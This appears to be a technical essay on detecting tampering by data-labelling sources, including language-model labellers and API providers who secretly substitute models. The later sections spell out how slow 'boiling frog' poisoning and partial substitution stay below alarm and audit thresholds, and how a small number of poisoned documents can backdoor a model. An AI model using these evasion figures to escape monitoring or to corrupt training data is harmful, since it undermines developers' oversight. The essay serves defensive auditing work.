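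The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, addresses both weaknesses. The developer specifies what the source's output looks like before the change and after it. Each new label then gets a score:

score = ln(probability of this label after the change / probability before it)

The running total is:

new total = old total + score, or zero if that would be negative

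To watch for a fall in "yes" labels from 50% to 45%, the developer scores each "yes" as ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.105 and each "no" as ln(0.55/0.50) = +0.095. The developer keeps a running total of the scores, resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative, and an alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. If a source answers no, no, yes, yes, the total goes from 0 to 0.095, 0.191 and 0.085, then resets to zero because the last "yes" would take it to −0.020.

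While the source is honest, the average score is −0.005 per label, and the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average is +0.005 and the total tends to climb. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long honest period from delaying detection. Without the reset, 10,000 honest labels would bring the total to about −50, and the source could then flip labels for ten weeks before the total returned to zero.

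### How long detection takes

The average score after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish the new distribution from the old one. For the fall from 50% to 45%:

divergence = 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.0050

The total therefore has to climb to its threshold at 0.0050 per label. According to Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a suitable threshold is the logarithm of the average number of labels between false alarms. This gives a simple formula for the detection delay, the number of labels between the start of the change and the alarm:

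delay ≈ ln(average number of labels between false alarms) / divergence

Suppose the developer accepts one false alarm per million labels, which is about one a year across all 20 sources. The delay is then 13.8 / 0.0050, or about 2,800 labels. The source would work for almost three weeks and flip about 140 labels before the alarm. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates the result that, when false alarms are very rare, no method can achieve a shorter worst-case average delay.

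Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10) / 0.0050 = 460 labels to the detection delay. The size of the change matters much more. The divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that size, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect, which helps attackers who alter their labels gradually.

At realistic false-alarm rates, the formula sets the threshold higher than necessary. Wang and Xie (2022) show in *Sequential change-point detection* that the average run between false alarms is longer than the formula implies. By a standard approximation, lowering the threshold from 13.8 to about 8.4 still gives one false alarm per million labels and cuts the delay to about 1,500 labels.

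The next table compares the formula with the adjusted CUSUM and with a single test at the end of each week. All three allow about one false alarm per million labels and detect only falls in the share of "yes" labels. Each CUSUM is set to detect the size of fall listed in its row.

| Fall in the share of "yes" labels | Delay by the formula | CUSUM with adjusted threshold | One test a week |
|---|---|---|---|
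| 10 points | 690 labels | 440 | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 2,800 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 2 points | 17,000 | 7,100 | 28,000 |
| 1 point | 69,000 | 22,000 | 130,000 |

The weekly test is nearly as good as the adjusted CUSUM for large changes, and it is easier to explain to a vendor. But it takes over six months on average to detect a two-point fall, while the adjusted CUSUM takes about seven weeks.

Published examples can make detection look faster than this. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a change of a tenth of a standard deviation, the same relative size as the fall from 50% to 45%, and detect it after 60 observations. They use a threshold of 2, which would produce a false alarm about once every 1,000 observations. In the running example, each source would produce about one false alarm a week. The delay in their example was also short by chance, since the average at that threshold is about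 250 observations.

CUSUM's main weakness is that the developer must specify the change in advance. The version above reacts to a fall in "yes" labels, so the developer needs another for a rise. It also reacts slowly to changes smaller than the one it was designed for. With the threshold at 8.4, it would need about 14,000 labels to detect a two-point fall, twice as many as a version designed for a fall of that size. Wang and Xie describe several remedies, including running a few versions in parallel and estimating the new distribution as the data arrives.

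### ADWIN and tests that stay valid

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) describes ADWIN, a method that detects change using a variable-length window of recent data. ADWIN divides the window at many possible points and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance plausibly allows, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while a source is stable and shrinks when the source changes, and the developer doesn't have to guess the size or speed of a change in advance.

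Shrinking the window to discard data from before a change suits a model that has to stay current. But the window then contains only the source's new behaviour, as eventually happens with any rolling baseline. A developer looking for tampering should therefore record every shrinkage as an alarm and keep the discarded data.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than 2,700 configurations in which no drift detector performed best for all types and speeds of drift.

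Other tests keep their false-alarm rate however often the developer checks. Such a test can be understood as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new label, at odds that are fair if the source hasn't changed. The gambler can't go into debt. If the source never changes, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. A developer who raises the alarm at $100 can therefore check after every label, for years, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

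Podkopaev and Ramdas use tests of this family to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They calculate an upper limit for a model's error rate on the original data and a lower limit for its error rate on new data, and raise an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. A developer could do the same with how often a source disagrees with independent labellers. A change in topics that leaves disagreement at 18% would be unlikely to cause an alarm.

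Such a test averages over all the data since it began. After 50 weeks of uncorrupted data, a five-point rise in disagreement would move the average by only a tenth of a point in its first week. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution, which is to start a new test at every point in time and raise the alarm when any of these tests does. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average time between false alarms, as with CUSUM.

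They also examined tests that look for any departure from a constant distribution. In their simulations, these tests reliably found only sharp changes. When the data had shifted before monitoring began, the tests found nothing, because the data never changed after that. Even after a detection, the evidence can fade as the shifted data becomes the "new normal".

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) extend the betting approach to data whose exact distribution is unknown. As an example, they applied it to the score difference in every regular-season game the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, played from 2010–11 to 2017–18. They looked for an improvement in the average difference from −1 or worse to better than +1. They assumed only that no team would win by more than 80 points, and chose a threshold that guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false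 alarms. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James rejoined the team.

Like those score differences, labelling times and quality scores have natural limits but no simple distribution. The guarantee also holds when the observations aren't independent, which is useful if labels arrive in batches of similar items.

### Harmless causes of drift

Honest sources change for many reasons. In medicine, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list new patient populations, new equipment, new clinical guidelines and seasonal illness such as flu. They distinguish three types of change:

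- In covariate shift, the items change but the right answer for each item stays the same. A hospital may begin to treat older patients.
- In label shift, some answers become more or less common, as flu does in winter, but the typical items for each answer stay the same.
- In concept drift, the items stay the same but their labels change, for example because of a new guideline.

Label flipping looks like concept drift. If a source starts to label borderline posts "acceptable", the cause may be a new guideline or a bribe.

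A change in the mix of items can also change the overall share of each label, even if the source labels each type of item as it did before. Suppose a source labels 80% of emails and 20% of social media posts "yes". If emails rise from 50% to 60% of the items it labels, its overall share of "yes" labels rises from 50% to 56%. Tracking emails and posts separately would show that the rate for each had stayed the same.

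New staff can cause drift simply by making more mistakes, unless half of the true answers are yes. If a tenth are yes and a source's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, its share of "yes" labels rises from 18% to 26%.

Sometimes only the measurement changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit, every customer gains an enquiry without becoming riskier. A stability measure would register this as a change in the customers.

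Automated systems often respond to drift by retraining the model on the newest data, which is a mistake if that data is corrupt. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that a detector that monitors error rates can fail to distinguish data corruption from real change. Their system can also alert a person and keep the current model, or return to the previous model if a retrained one does badly in a trial.

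The extra caution often lowered the system's score. The researchers scored each system by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. On a stream of data with deliberately corrupted features, their system rolled back but still scored lower than systems that only retrained. When the penalty for retraining was low, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of 13 streams. However, those scores measure overall accuracy, which an attacker who wants a backdoor may not reduce at all. A developer who suspects tampering has more reason to hold back a source's new data until someone has examined it.

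### Comparison with peer sources

Many harmless causes of change affect every source at once. A developer can rule them out by assigning items to sources at random and comparing each source with the others in the same week. All 20 sources then work under the same guidelines and receive the same mix of items, apart from chance differences.

If the share of true answers that are yes falls to 40%, every honest source drops to about 42% "yes" labels. That is five standard deviations below its own baseline, so all 20 sources would set off an alarm, though none would stand out from the rest. A source that also changed 50 labels from yes to no would be at 37%, about three standard deviations below the others.

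Comparing a source with its 19 peers loses little statistical power, because the peers' average varies much less than a single source does. If some sources have always been stricter than others, the developer can subtract the peers' average change from each source's own change. With a ten-week baseline, a five-point fall is still 2.9 standard deviations.

| What happened | Change from the source's own baseline | Change relative to peers | Agreement with independent labellers |
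|---|---|---|---|
| True answers go from 50% to 40% yes | −8 points | 0 | 82% |
| Everyone adopts a stricter guideline | −5 points | 0 | 82% |
| Only this source adopts the guideline | −5 points | −5 points | 78% |
| This source changes 50 labels from yes to no | −5 points | −5 points | 79% |
| This source changes 25 labels each way | 0 | 0 | 79% |

The third and fourth rows are almost identical. Comparing a vendor with its peers rules out causes they share, but a misunderstood guideline at one vendor still looks like tampering. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the changed labels, ask the vendor what happened that week and check whether its staff received different instructions.

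The method also fails if the peers aren't independent. If ten of the 20 vendors use the same subcontractor and it is corrupt, the data from all ten shifts together, and the honest vendors look just as unusual as the corrupt ones.

Developers can't assign items at random when sources choose their own material, as websites do, but they can partly compensate by adjusting for differences between items. Hospitals that use CUSUM to monitor surgeons have the same problem, because a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will lose more of them. They can score each operation against the patient's risk beforehand. Similarly, a developer can score each label against the share of "yes" labels that other sources give to that kind of item. The adjustment is only as good as the categories, because two vendors' "product reviews" may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

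### Drift alarms in a network-security experiment

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether drift alarms coincide with tampering. They trained five classifiers on network traffic from internet-connected devices, updating them continuously as data arrived. In one attack they replaced labels with random wrong ones, and in the other they added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. They varied the share of tampered examples from none to all. They monitored the classifiers' output with three drift detectors, including ADWIN, and concentrated on the most sensitive one, the Early Drift Detection Method.

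None of its alarms coincided with a flipped label. For added noise, six of the combinations they tested each had one alarm that fell on a tampered example. In one of these six, the detector raised 24 alarms in total.

The number of alarms was no better a guide to whether labels had been flipped. One classifier had 13 alarms with no flipped labels, 13 when 40% were flipped and 10 when all of them were. Another had two alarms in one run on untampered data and 13 in a second run that should have been equivalent. Much of the variation may therefore be unrelated to the attacks.

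The experiment used only one dataset and did not compare repeated runs. No alarm matched a flipped label even when every label was wrong, which is odd because any alarm within the tampered data should then have counted as a match. The alarms and the flips may have come from different parts of the data.

The result is still plausible, because if an attacker spreads flipped labels evenly through the data from the start, there is no change for a drift detector to find. The detectors also monitored a classifier's errors on a single combined stream. A developer who tracks each source's labels separately has a better chance of noticing when one source changes.

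## When the labellers are language models

A language model can also be a source of labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how developers use models as judges, which choose the better of two responses in place of a human labeller. Developers also use these judges to filter data, keeping an example only if enough judges agree on it.

Language models often take over labelling after their labels have been compared with people's. *Auto-Features* (2026) made this comparison to extend a collection of 430 car adverts beyond what its human labellers had covered. On the existing data, kappa was 0.68 between a model and a human, and 0.64 between two humans. The two figures come from different samples, so the paper concluded only that the model was as reliable as one more human labeller.

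Using a model as a labeller affects both drift and agreement. A provider can alter or replace a model without changing its name, which could change every label from one day to the next. But a developer can check for drift by asking a model the same questions repeatedly, whereas a person would remember them or get bored. Two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be poor evidence that the labels are right.

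### Asking the same questions again

If a developer repeats old items, a change in the mix of items can't be mistaken for a change in the source.

Suppose one of the 20 sources is a model that gives the same label 98% of the time when it receives an item again. The provider replaces it with an equally accurate model that makes some different mistakes, so its labels match the old ones on 92% of items. Agreement with independent labellers stays at 82%, and the share of "yes" labels stays at 50%. However, resending about 85 items and comparing the new labels with the old ones would detect the replacement 80% of the time, with a 1% false-alarm rate, according to the sample-size formula used for agreement rates.

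If the provider sends only a tenth of the items to the new model, the match rate falls to 97.4%, and the developer needs about 5,900 repeated items to detect the change. A provider that wants to save money without getting caught therefore has a reason to mix the two models.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops an audit of this kind for longer answers. The auditor chooses a fixed set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages, and collects about ten answers to each. The auditor also needs a reference sample of answers to the same prompts, from either a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. A two-sample test then estimates whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

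The test uses maximum mean discrepancy with a simpler similarity score than one based on embeddings. Two answers to the same prompt count as similar if their text matches at many positions.

With 250 answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77% against altered versions of a model. Some of these were quantised, meaning that the model's numbers were stored less precisely to reduce running costs. Others had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable. The test also detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. If an attacker retrains a model to mislabel one topic, the change might therefore be detectable from its answers on unrelated topics, although a narrower edit could be harder to detect.

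In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could compare each service's answers with those from their own copies. Eleven services gave detectably different answers. In some cases, the difference was larger than if the provider had substituted an entirely different model.

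### How mixing defeated the early tests

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, cite work showing that providers can evade audits by answering only some requests with a substitute model, and they designed their own test to cope better with this. The auditor sends the provider 100 ordinary user prompts, once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its words, then finds where the provider's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so if too many answers fall in one part of it, the models probably differ.

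The researchers varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. For three models stored at 4-bit precision, the averages were 39%, 64% and 59%, compared with 21%, 63% and 50% for the maximum mean discrepancy test. Neither test reliably detected most 8-bit versions, which are closer to the originals. Hidden instructions that disabled a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with an average power of 86% to 90%.

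Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found that both tests still failed to detect a substitute that supplied only 10% of a service's answers. They allowed 200 requests and set the alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate the different settings that honest providers use.

### Two methods from October 2026

Mei and colleagues look for individual answers that don't fit the claimed model. The auditor runs a trusted copy and calculates the surprisal of each word, which is high when the copy gives that word a low probability. Each answer then gets a score:

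score = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together. The auditor compensates by choosing a single temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are) that makes the scores average about zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, chance would produce about 0.3 answers this unusual in 200. The alarm threshold is higher, at six to nine, because some honest settings also produce unusual answers. If a provider substitutes 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the other model, and nearly half of these may have to be this unusual to trigger the alarm. If it substitutes 5%, only about ten come from the other model.

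The researchers tested 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. With 200 requests, the method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of them. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services. In the hardest case, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. On long answers, the method caught this substitute in at most 7% of audits, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers.

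Both this method and the test by Zhu and colleagues require a copy of the model, so an outside auditor can't use them on models that companies keep private. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires only access to a trusted service. The auditor sends five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a number or a colour at random, 50 times each. Different models tend to give different answers, so the auditor uses a chi-squared test to compare the answers with a stored reference sample of 1,000 per prompt, then combines the five results into one.

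The researchers tested all 240 ways to substitute one of 16 models for another. For the four models they examined most closely, over 99.5% of the decisions were correct when every answer came from a single model. An audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The method can also estimate the share of substituted answers, but the researchers tested this only in simulation. When half of the answers came from the substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and about three with 1,000.

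| Audit | Requests to the service | Share substituted | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | all | 77% (median, quantised or watermarked models) | 5% by design |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | averaged from none to all | 39–64% (4-bit models) | 6–9% on the same models run on different hardware |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | 10% | at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases | at most 6.9% on honest services |
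| Miao, Huang and colleagues | 250 | all | over 99.5% of decisions correct for four models | 5% by design |

A dishonest provider could notice that someone has asked for a random colour 50 times and send those requests to the real model. Ordinary prompts sent once each are harder to recognise as a test. A developer who buys labels can disguise an audit further by mixing old items in with each week's new ones.

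### Honest differences in serving software

Two honest providers can run the same model and still give different answers. They may use different temperatures, store the model at different precisions or discourage repetition to different degrees. Some add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer doesn't see. In the 2024 audit, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers.

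Even a missing space can cause an alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that a maximum mean discrepancy test rejected one company's version of a Mistral model every time. That version left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted all the text by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Mei and colleagues set their threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and using the one that produced the most unusual answers. When they left out settings that discourage repetition, their test wrongly flagged the model's own developer in 27% of audits of short answers. However, tolerating more settings also makes dishonest providers harder to detect. Without the temperature adjustment, the threshold had to cover every honest temperature, and the test no longer detected 10% substitutions in three of the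 four main comparisons.

The multiple-choice audit is also sensitive to settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash failed almost every audit after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case.

These are false alarms for someone who only wants to know whether a provider serves the right model. A developer that buys labels may still want to hear about them, because a new hidden instruction can change the labels as much as a new model can. A developer that runs a downloadable model on its own machines avoids the uncertainty, because it controls the settings and can use a hash to check that nobody has altered the model's files.

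### When two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a second set of questions with more options, the figures were 42% for 349 models and 13% for random choices. More accurate models tended to share more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

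*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate of shared errors. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

With yes/no labels, two models that are wrong about the same item always agree, so it matters how often that happens. Hossain and colleagues measured this using pairs of chatbot responses where they knew which response was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means both models err on exactly the same items.

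In the running example, the source and the checker each err on 10% of items. If r is the correlation between their errors:

share of items both get wrong = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9

agreement rate = 0.8 + 2 × (share both get wrong)

The table applies correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, and assumes that the checker relabels all 1,000 of a source's items in a week.

| Pair of labellers | Error correlation | Agreement rate | Source's 100 errors that the checker contradicts | Wrong labels among those they agree on |
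|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 82% | 90 | 1.2% |
| A leading model and a small one | 0.07 | 83% | 84 | 2.0% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 90% | 52 | 5.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 92% | 40 | 6.6% |
| Two copies of one model | 1 | 100% | 0 | 10% |

The source is right 90% of the time in every row. Its rate of agreement with the checker rises from 82% to 100% only because the checker repeats more of the source's mistakes. Keeping only the items on which both labellers agree also helps less as their errors become more correlated. This filter removes most errors when the labellers' errors are independent, but leaves 6.6% of the kept labels wrong when the correlation is 0.56.

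A developer who overlooks the shared mistakes will also set the alarm threshold too low. If the normal agreement rate is 92% but the developer expects 82%, a source could flip 12% of its labels at random and still match the expected rate. If the developer knows the normal rate, the shared mistakes make tampering easier to detect. Catching a source that flips 5% of its labels would take about 460 checks instead of 1,500, because fewer ordinary disagreements obscure the flips. This works only if the tampering affects just one of the two models. If both learned from the same corrupted web pages, they may give the same wrong labels and continue to agree.

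### Why adding more models helps little

A common way to express the effect of shared errors is to calculate how many independent labellers would give an equally precise average:

equivalent number = number of labellers / (1 + (number of labellers − 1) × average correlation)

Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / 2.12 = 1.4 independent models. As the number of models grows, this figure approaches one divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

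Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were worth 2.2 independent models. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 29 of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

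In that test, an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and many items were ambiguous. But difficulty explained only a small part of the result. Kohli estimated that, even allowing for hard items, nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, while the real panel reached 72%. Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps across the four datasets tested. Dawid–Skene assumes that errors are independent, so it counts shared mistakes as evidence that an answer is correct.

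### Choosing a second labeller

As a second labeller, a model from a different company is better than another copy of the same model, but its errors are not necessarily independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more mistakes, but only by two to seven percentage points. They also found two models, from Google and Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

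Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared far fewer mistakes with the leading models but were much less accurate, at 66%. In the running example, a checker with that accuracy and a correlation of 0.07 would agree with an honest source on about 65% of items. Catching a source that flips 5% of its labels would take about 10,500 checks. This may still be practical, because a small model can relabel all 1,000 items every week with little compute, reaching 10,500 checks in under 11 weeks.

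Using models with different training data should help too, especially against tampering, since a corrupted page can't directly affect a model that never learned from it. But companies rarely disclose enough about their data for a developer to confirm that it differs. A developer can more easily measure how often two models mislabel the same items in a trusted reference set. If each model mislabels 10% of items, two independent models would both be wrong on about one item in 100, while two whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on about six.

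Comparing each model with people can miss errors that the models share. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), model judges agreed with humans about as well as two humans agreed with each other, yet the models shared about two-thirds of their errors. Human labellers are usually more independent. On Kohli's measure of independence, people scored between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

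A developer who can have people check only a few items should include some where the models agree, because reviewing only disagreements would never find a mistake the models share. Disagreements are still useful for finding difficult items. In *CulturalRiddles*, human disagreement about whether an answer was correct was 8.4 times as common when the model judges disagreed as when they agreed.

### People who secretly use a model

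A human labeller stops being independent if they paste each item into a chatbot and submit its answer. If the source and the checker use the same chatbot, the developer is paying two people for one model's opinion. The labellers' agreement rate approaches 100%, while their accuracy remains that of the chatbot.

Sources that share a model can also distort majority votes. Suppose eight of the 20 sources secretly use the same model, and each item goes to three sources at random. On about 34% of items, at least two of the three will be using that model, so its answer wins whatever the third source says. Even if none of the eight intends to tamper with the data, anyone who corrupted the model could change all of their labels at once.

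An unexpected rise in agreement or a sudden drop in the time per label may be a sign that labellers are copying a language model's answers. A more specific test is to run popular models on the trusted reference set and check whether labellers repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong on ten of 100 yes/no items. An equally accurate honest labeller whose errors are unrelated to the model's would give the same wrong answer on about one of those ten, and would do so on five or more only 0.2% of the time. Someone who copies the model would match it on all ten.

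In practice, some items mislead both people and models, so honest labellers will match more often than that. The developer can find the normal rate by having a few people label the same items under supervision, without access to a model. The test works only if the developer tries the model the labeller is using, or one that makes similar mistakes.

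## Attackers who change a source slowly

In May 2025, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partner agencies advised operators of AI systems that gradual change is more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. They reasoned that attackers often want to alter a model's behaviour quickly and by a large amount.

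That may be true of attackers who make no effort to hide. But anyone can read the guidance, and an attacker who works slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold benefits when a developer follows it. The agencies wrote the rule for monitoring deployed systems, not for vetting labellers, and they present it only as a likelihood. However, they also recommend regularly retraining on the latest data to correct drift, which in this case would train the model on the attacker's false labels.

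### Rolling and fixed baselines

Suppose one of the 20 sources in the running example starts changing "yes" labels to "no". It changes one label in the first week, two in the second and so on, so its share of "yes" labels falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. In week 50 it changes 50 labels, which brings the total to 1,275.

If the developer compares each week with the previous four, the baseline is on average 2.5 weeks old, so it lies only 0.25 points above the current share. Chance makes this difference vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the developer sets an alarm that an honest source triggers in 0.1% of weeks, an honest source has about a 5% chance of triggering it over 50 weeks, and the tampering source has about an 8% chance.

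| Baseline | Gap in week 50 | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling, previous 4 weeks | 0.25 points | 0.1 |
| Rolling, previous 10 weeks | 0.55 points | 0.3 |
| Rolling, previous 52 weeks | 2.6 points | 1.7 |
| Fixed, ten weeks before the tampering began | 5 points | 3.0 |

With the fixed baseline, the same alarm has more than a 50% chance of going off by week 30, and by then the source has changed 465 labels. A longer rolling baseline helps, but it still fills up with the source's tampered output.

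Agreement rates have the same weakness if the developer compares them only with the source's recent record. By week 50, the source's agreement with independent labellers has fallen from 82% to about 79%, but the change from one month to the next is far too small to notice.

### How many labels a patient attacker can flip

An attacker can also make one small change and keep it constant. For a constant change, the CUSUM delay formula shows how many labels the source can flip before the expected alarm. If δ is the fall in the share of "yes" labels, written as a fraction, and the share starts near 50%, the divergence is approximately 2δ². Therefore:

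delay ≈ h / (2δ²)

Here h is the natural logarithm of the average number of labels between false alarms. The source flips a share δ of its labels during the delay, so:

labels flipped before the alarm ≈ δ × h / (2δ²) = h / (2δ)

With one false alarm per million labels, h is 13.8. A source that shifts its share by five points flips about 140 labels before the alarm, and one that shifts it by one point flips about 690. Halving the shift doubles the total number of false labels.

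| Fall in the share of "yes" labels | Labels flipped, by the formula | Labels flipped, CUSUM with adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 69 | 44 |
| 5 points | 140 | 75 |
| 2 points | 350 | 140 |
| 1 point | 690 | 220 |

The last column uses the lower thresholds that still give one false alarm per million labels. With these thresholds, going from five points to one roughly triples the number of false labels, from 75 to 220, instead of multiplying it by five. The attacker also has to wait 22 weeks instead of a week and a half.

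The formula stops being useful for shifts below about a quarter of a point, because the expected delay is then longer than the average run between false alarms. An alarm therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the source is tampering.

Agreement checks follow the same rule, but a source can flip more labels before an alarm because independent labellers see only one label in ten. At the same false-alarm rate, a source that flips 5% of its labels at random would flip about 1,700 before the expected alarm. A source that flips 1% would flip about 8,300, but over 16 years.

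More false labels don't always do more harm. If an attack works only when a large share of the training data is false, spreading the false labels over more data weakens it. Changing a source slowly helps the attacker when the number of false examples matters rather than their share, as in the study where 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in a large language model.

### The boiling frog experiments

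Security researchers call this strategy a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested it on data from Abilene, a network that linked American research institutions. The monitor they studied uses principal component analysis to summarise how traffic on all the network's links rises and falls together, using a few patterns. It raises an alarm when traffic doesn't fit those patterns.

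The monitor normally missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. The researchers simulated an attacker who sent extra traffic along the target route during the monitor's training week. Raising traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the share of missed attacks, and raising it by 10% increased the share to 24%.

The slow version was more effective. An attacker who added enough traffic to raise the volume by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading detection. The monitor relearned its patterns from recent traffic, so each increase made the next one look more normal. Using more patterns didn't protect it. A follow-up study, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), found that the slow approach greatly reduced the extra traffic needed and lengthened the campaign only moderately.

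### When a limited share of the data stops the attack

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far an attacker can move a detector's baseline. The detector averages past examples and raises an alarm when a new one is too far from the average. Examples that pass become part of the baseline, so an attacker can gradually move the average towards something the detector would originally have rejected.

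Let D be how far the attacker wants to move the average, as a multiple of the alarm distance, and let n be the number of examples in the baseline at the start. If every new example comes from the attacker, the number of examples needed is:

rolling baseline of fixed size: n × D

baseline that keeps everything: at least n × (e^D − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a baseline of 4,000 examples.

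| Distance to move the average | Examples needed, rolling baseline | Examples needed, everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm distance | 4,000 | 6,900 |
| 3 alarm distances | 12,000 | 76,000 |
| 5 alarm distances | 20,000 | 590,000 |

Keeping all past examples in the baseline slows the attacker because each new example has less influence than the last. It doesn't stop the attack, and the baseline adapts just as slowly to legitimate changes in the source.

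Honest data can stop it altogether. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new examples, those examples push the average outwards while the honest ones pull it back. The pull grows with the distance already covered, and the two forces balance when:

ν = (1 − ν) × D, or D = ν / (1 − ν)

On average, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can't get beyond 0.053 alarm distances, however long the attack lasts. With 15% of the data, the limit is 0.18.

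Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 types of web server attack. For the detector to accept an attack, the attacker had to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. In a simulation of one attack with a theoretical minimum of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

This protection disappears when a source has its own rolling baseline, because the source then supplies all the data in that baseline. Pooling the baseline across 20 equal sources reduces one attacker's share to 5%. It also makes detection somewhat less sensitive, because a pooled baseline can't show that an unusually strict source has become lenient.

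### Detectors that resisted poisoning

Some later detectors were harder to mislead. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An unusually large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The data came from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The paper assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings. The detector was regularly retrained on new readings that hadn't triggered an alarm.

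Neither of their two methods for generating misleading readings could hide any of the ten attacks they tested. The simpler method could, however, hide some attacks on artificial signals that varied between −1 and 1, including changes as large as 0.4. The plant's readings may have been harder to falsify because physical laws connect them. For example, a tank's level should rise when water flows into it. A source's yes/no labels have few such constraints, so this result offers limited reassurance about label flipping.

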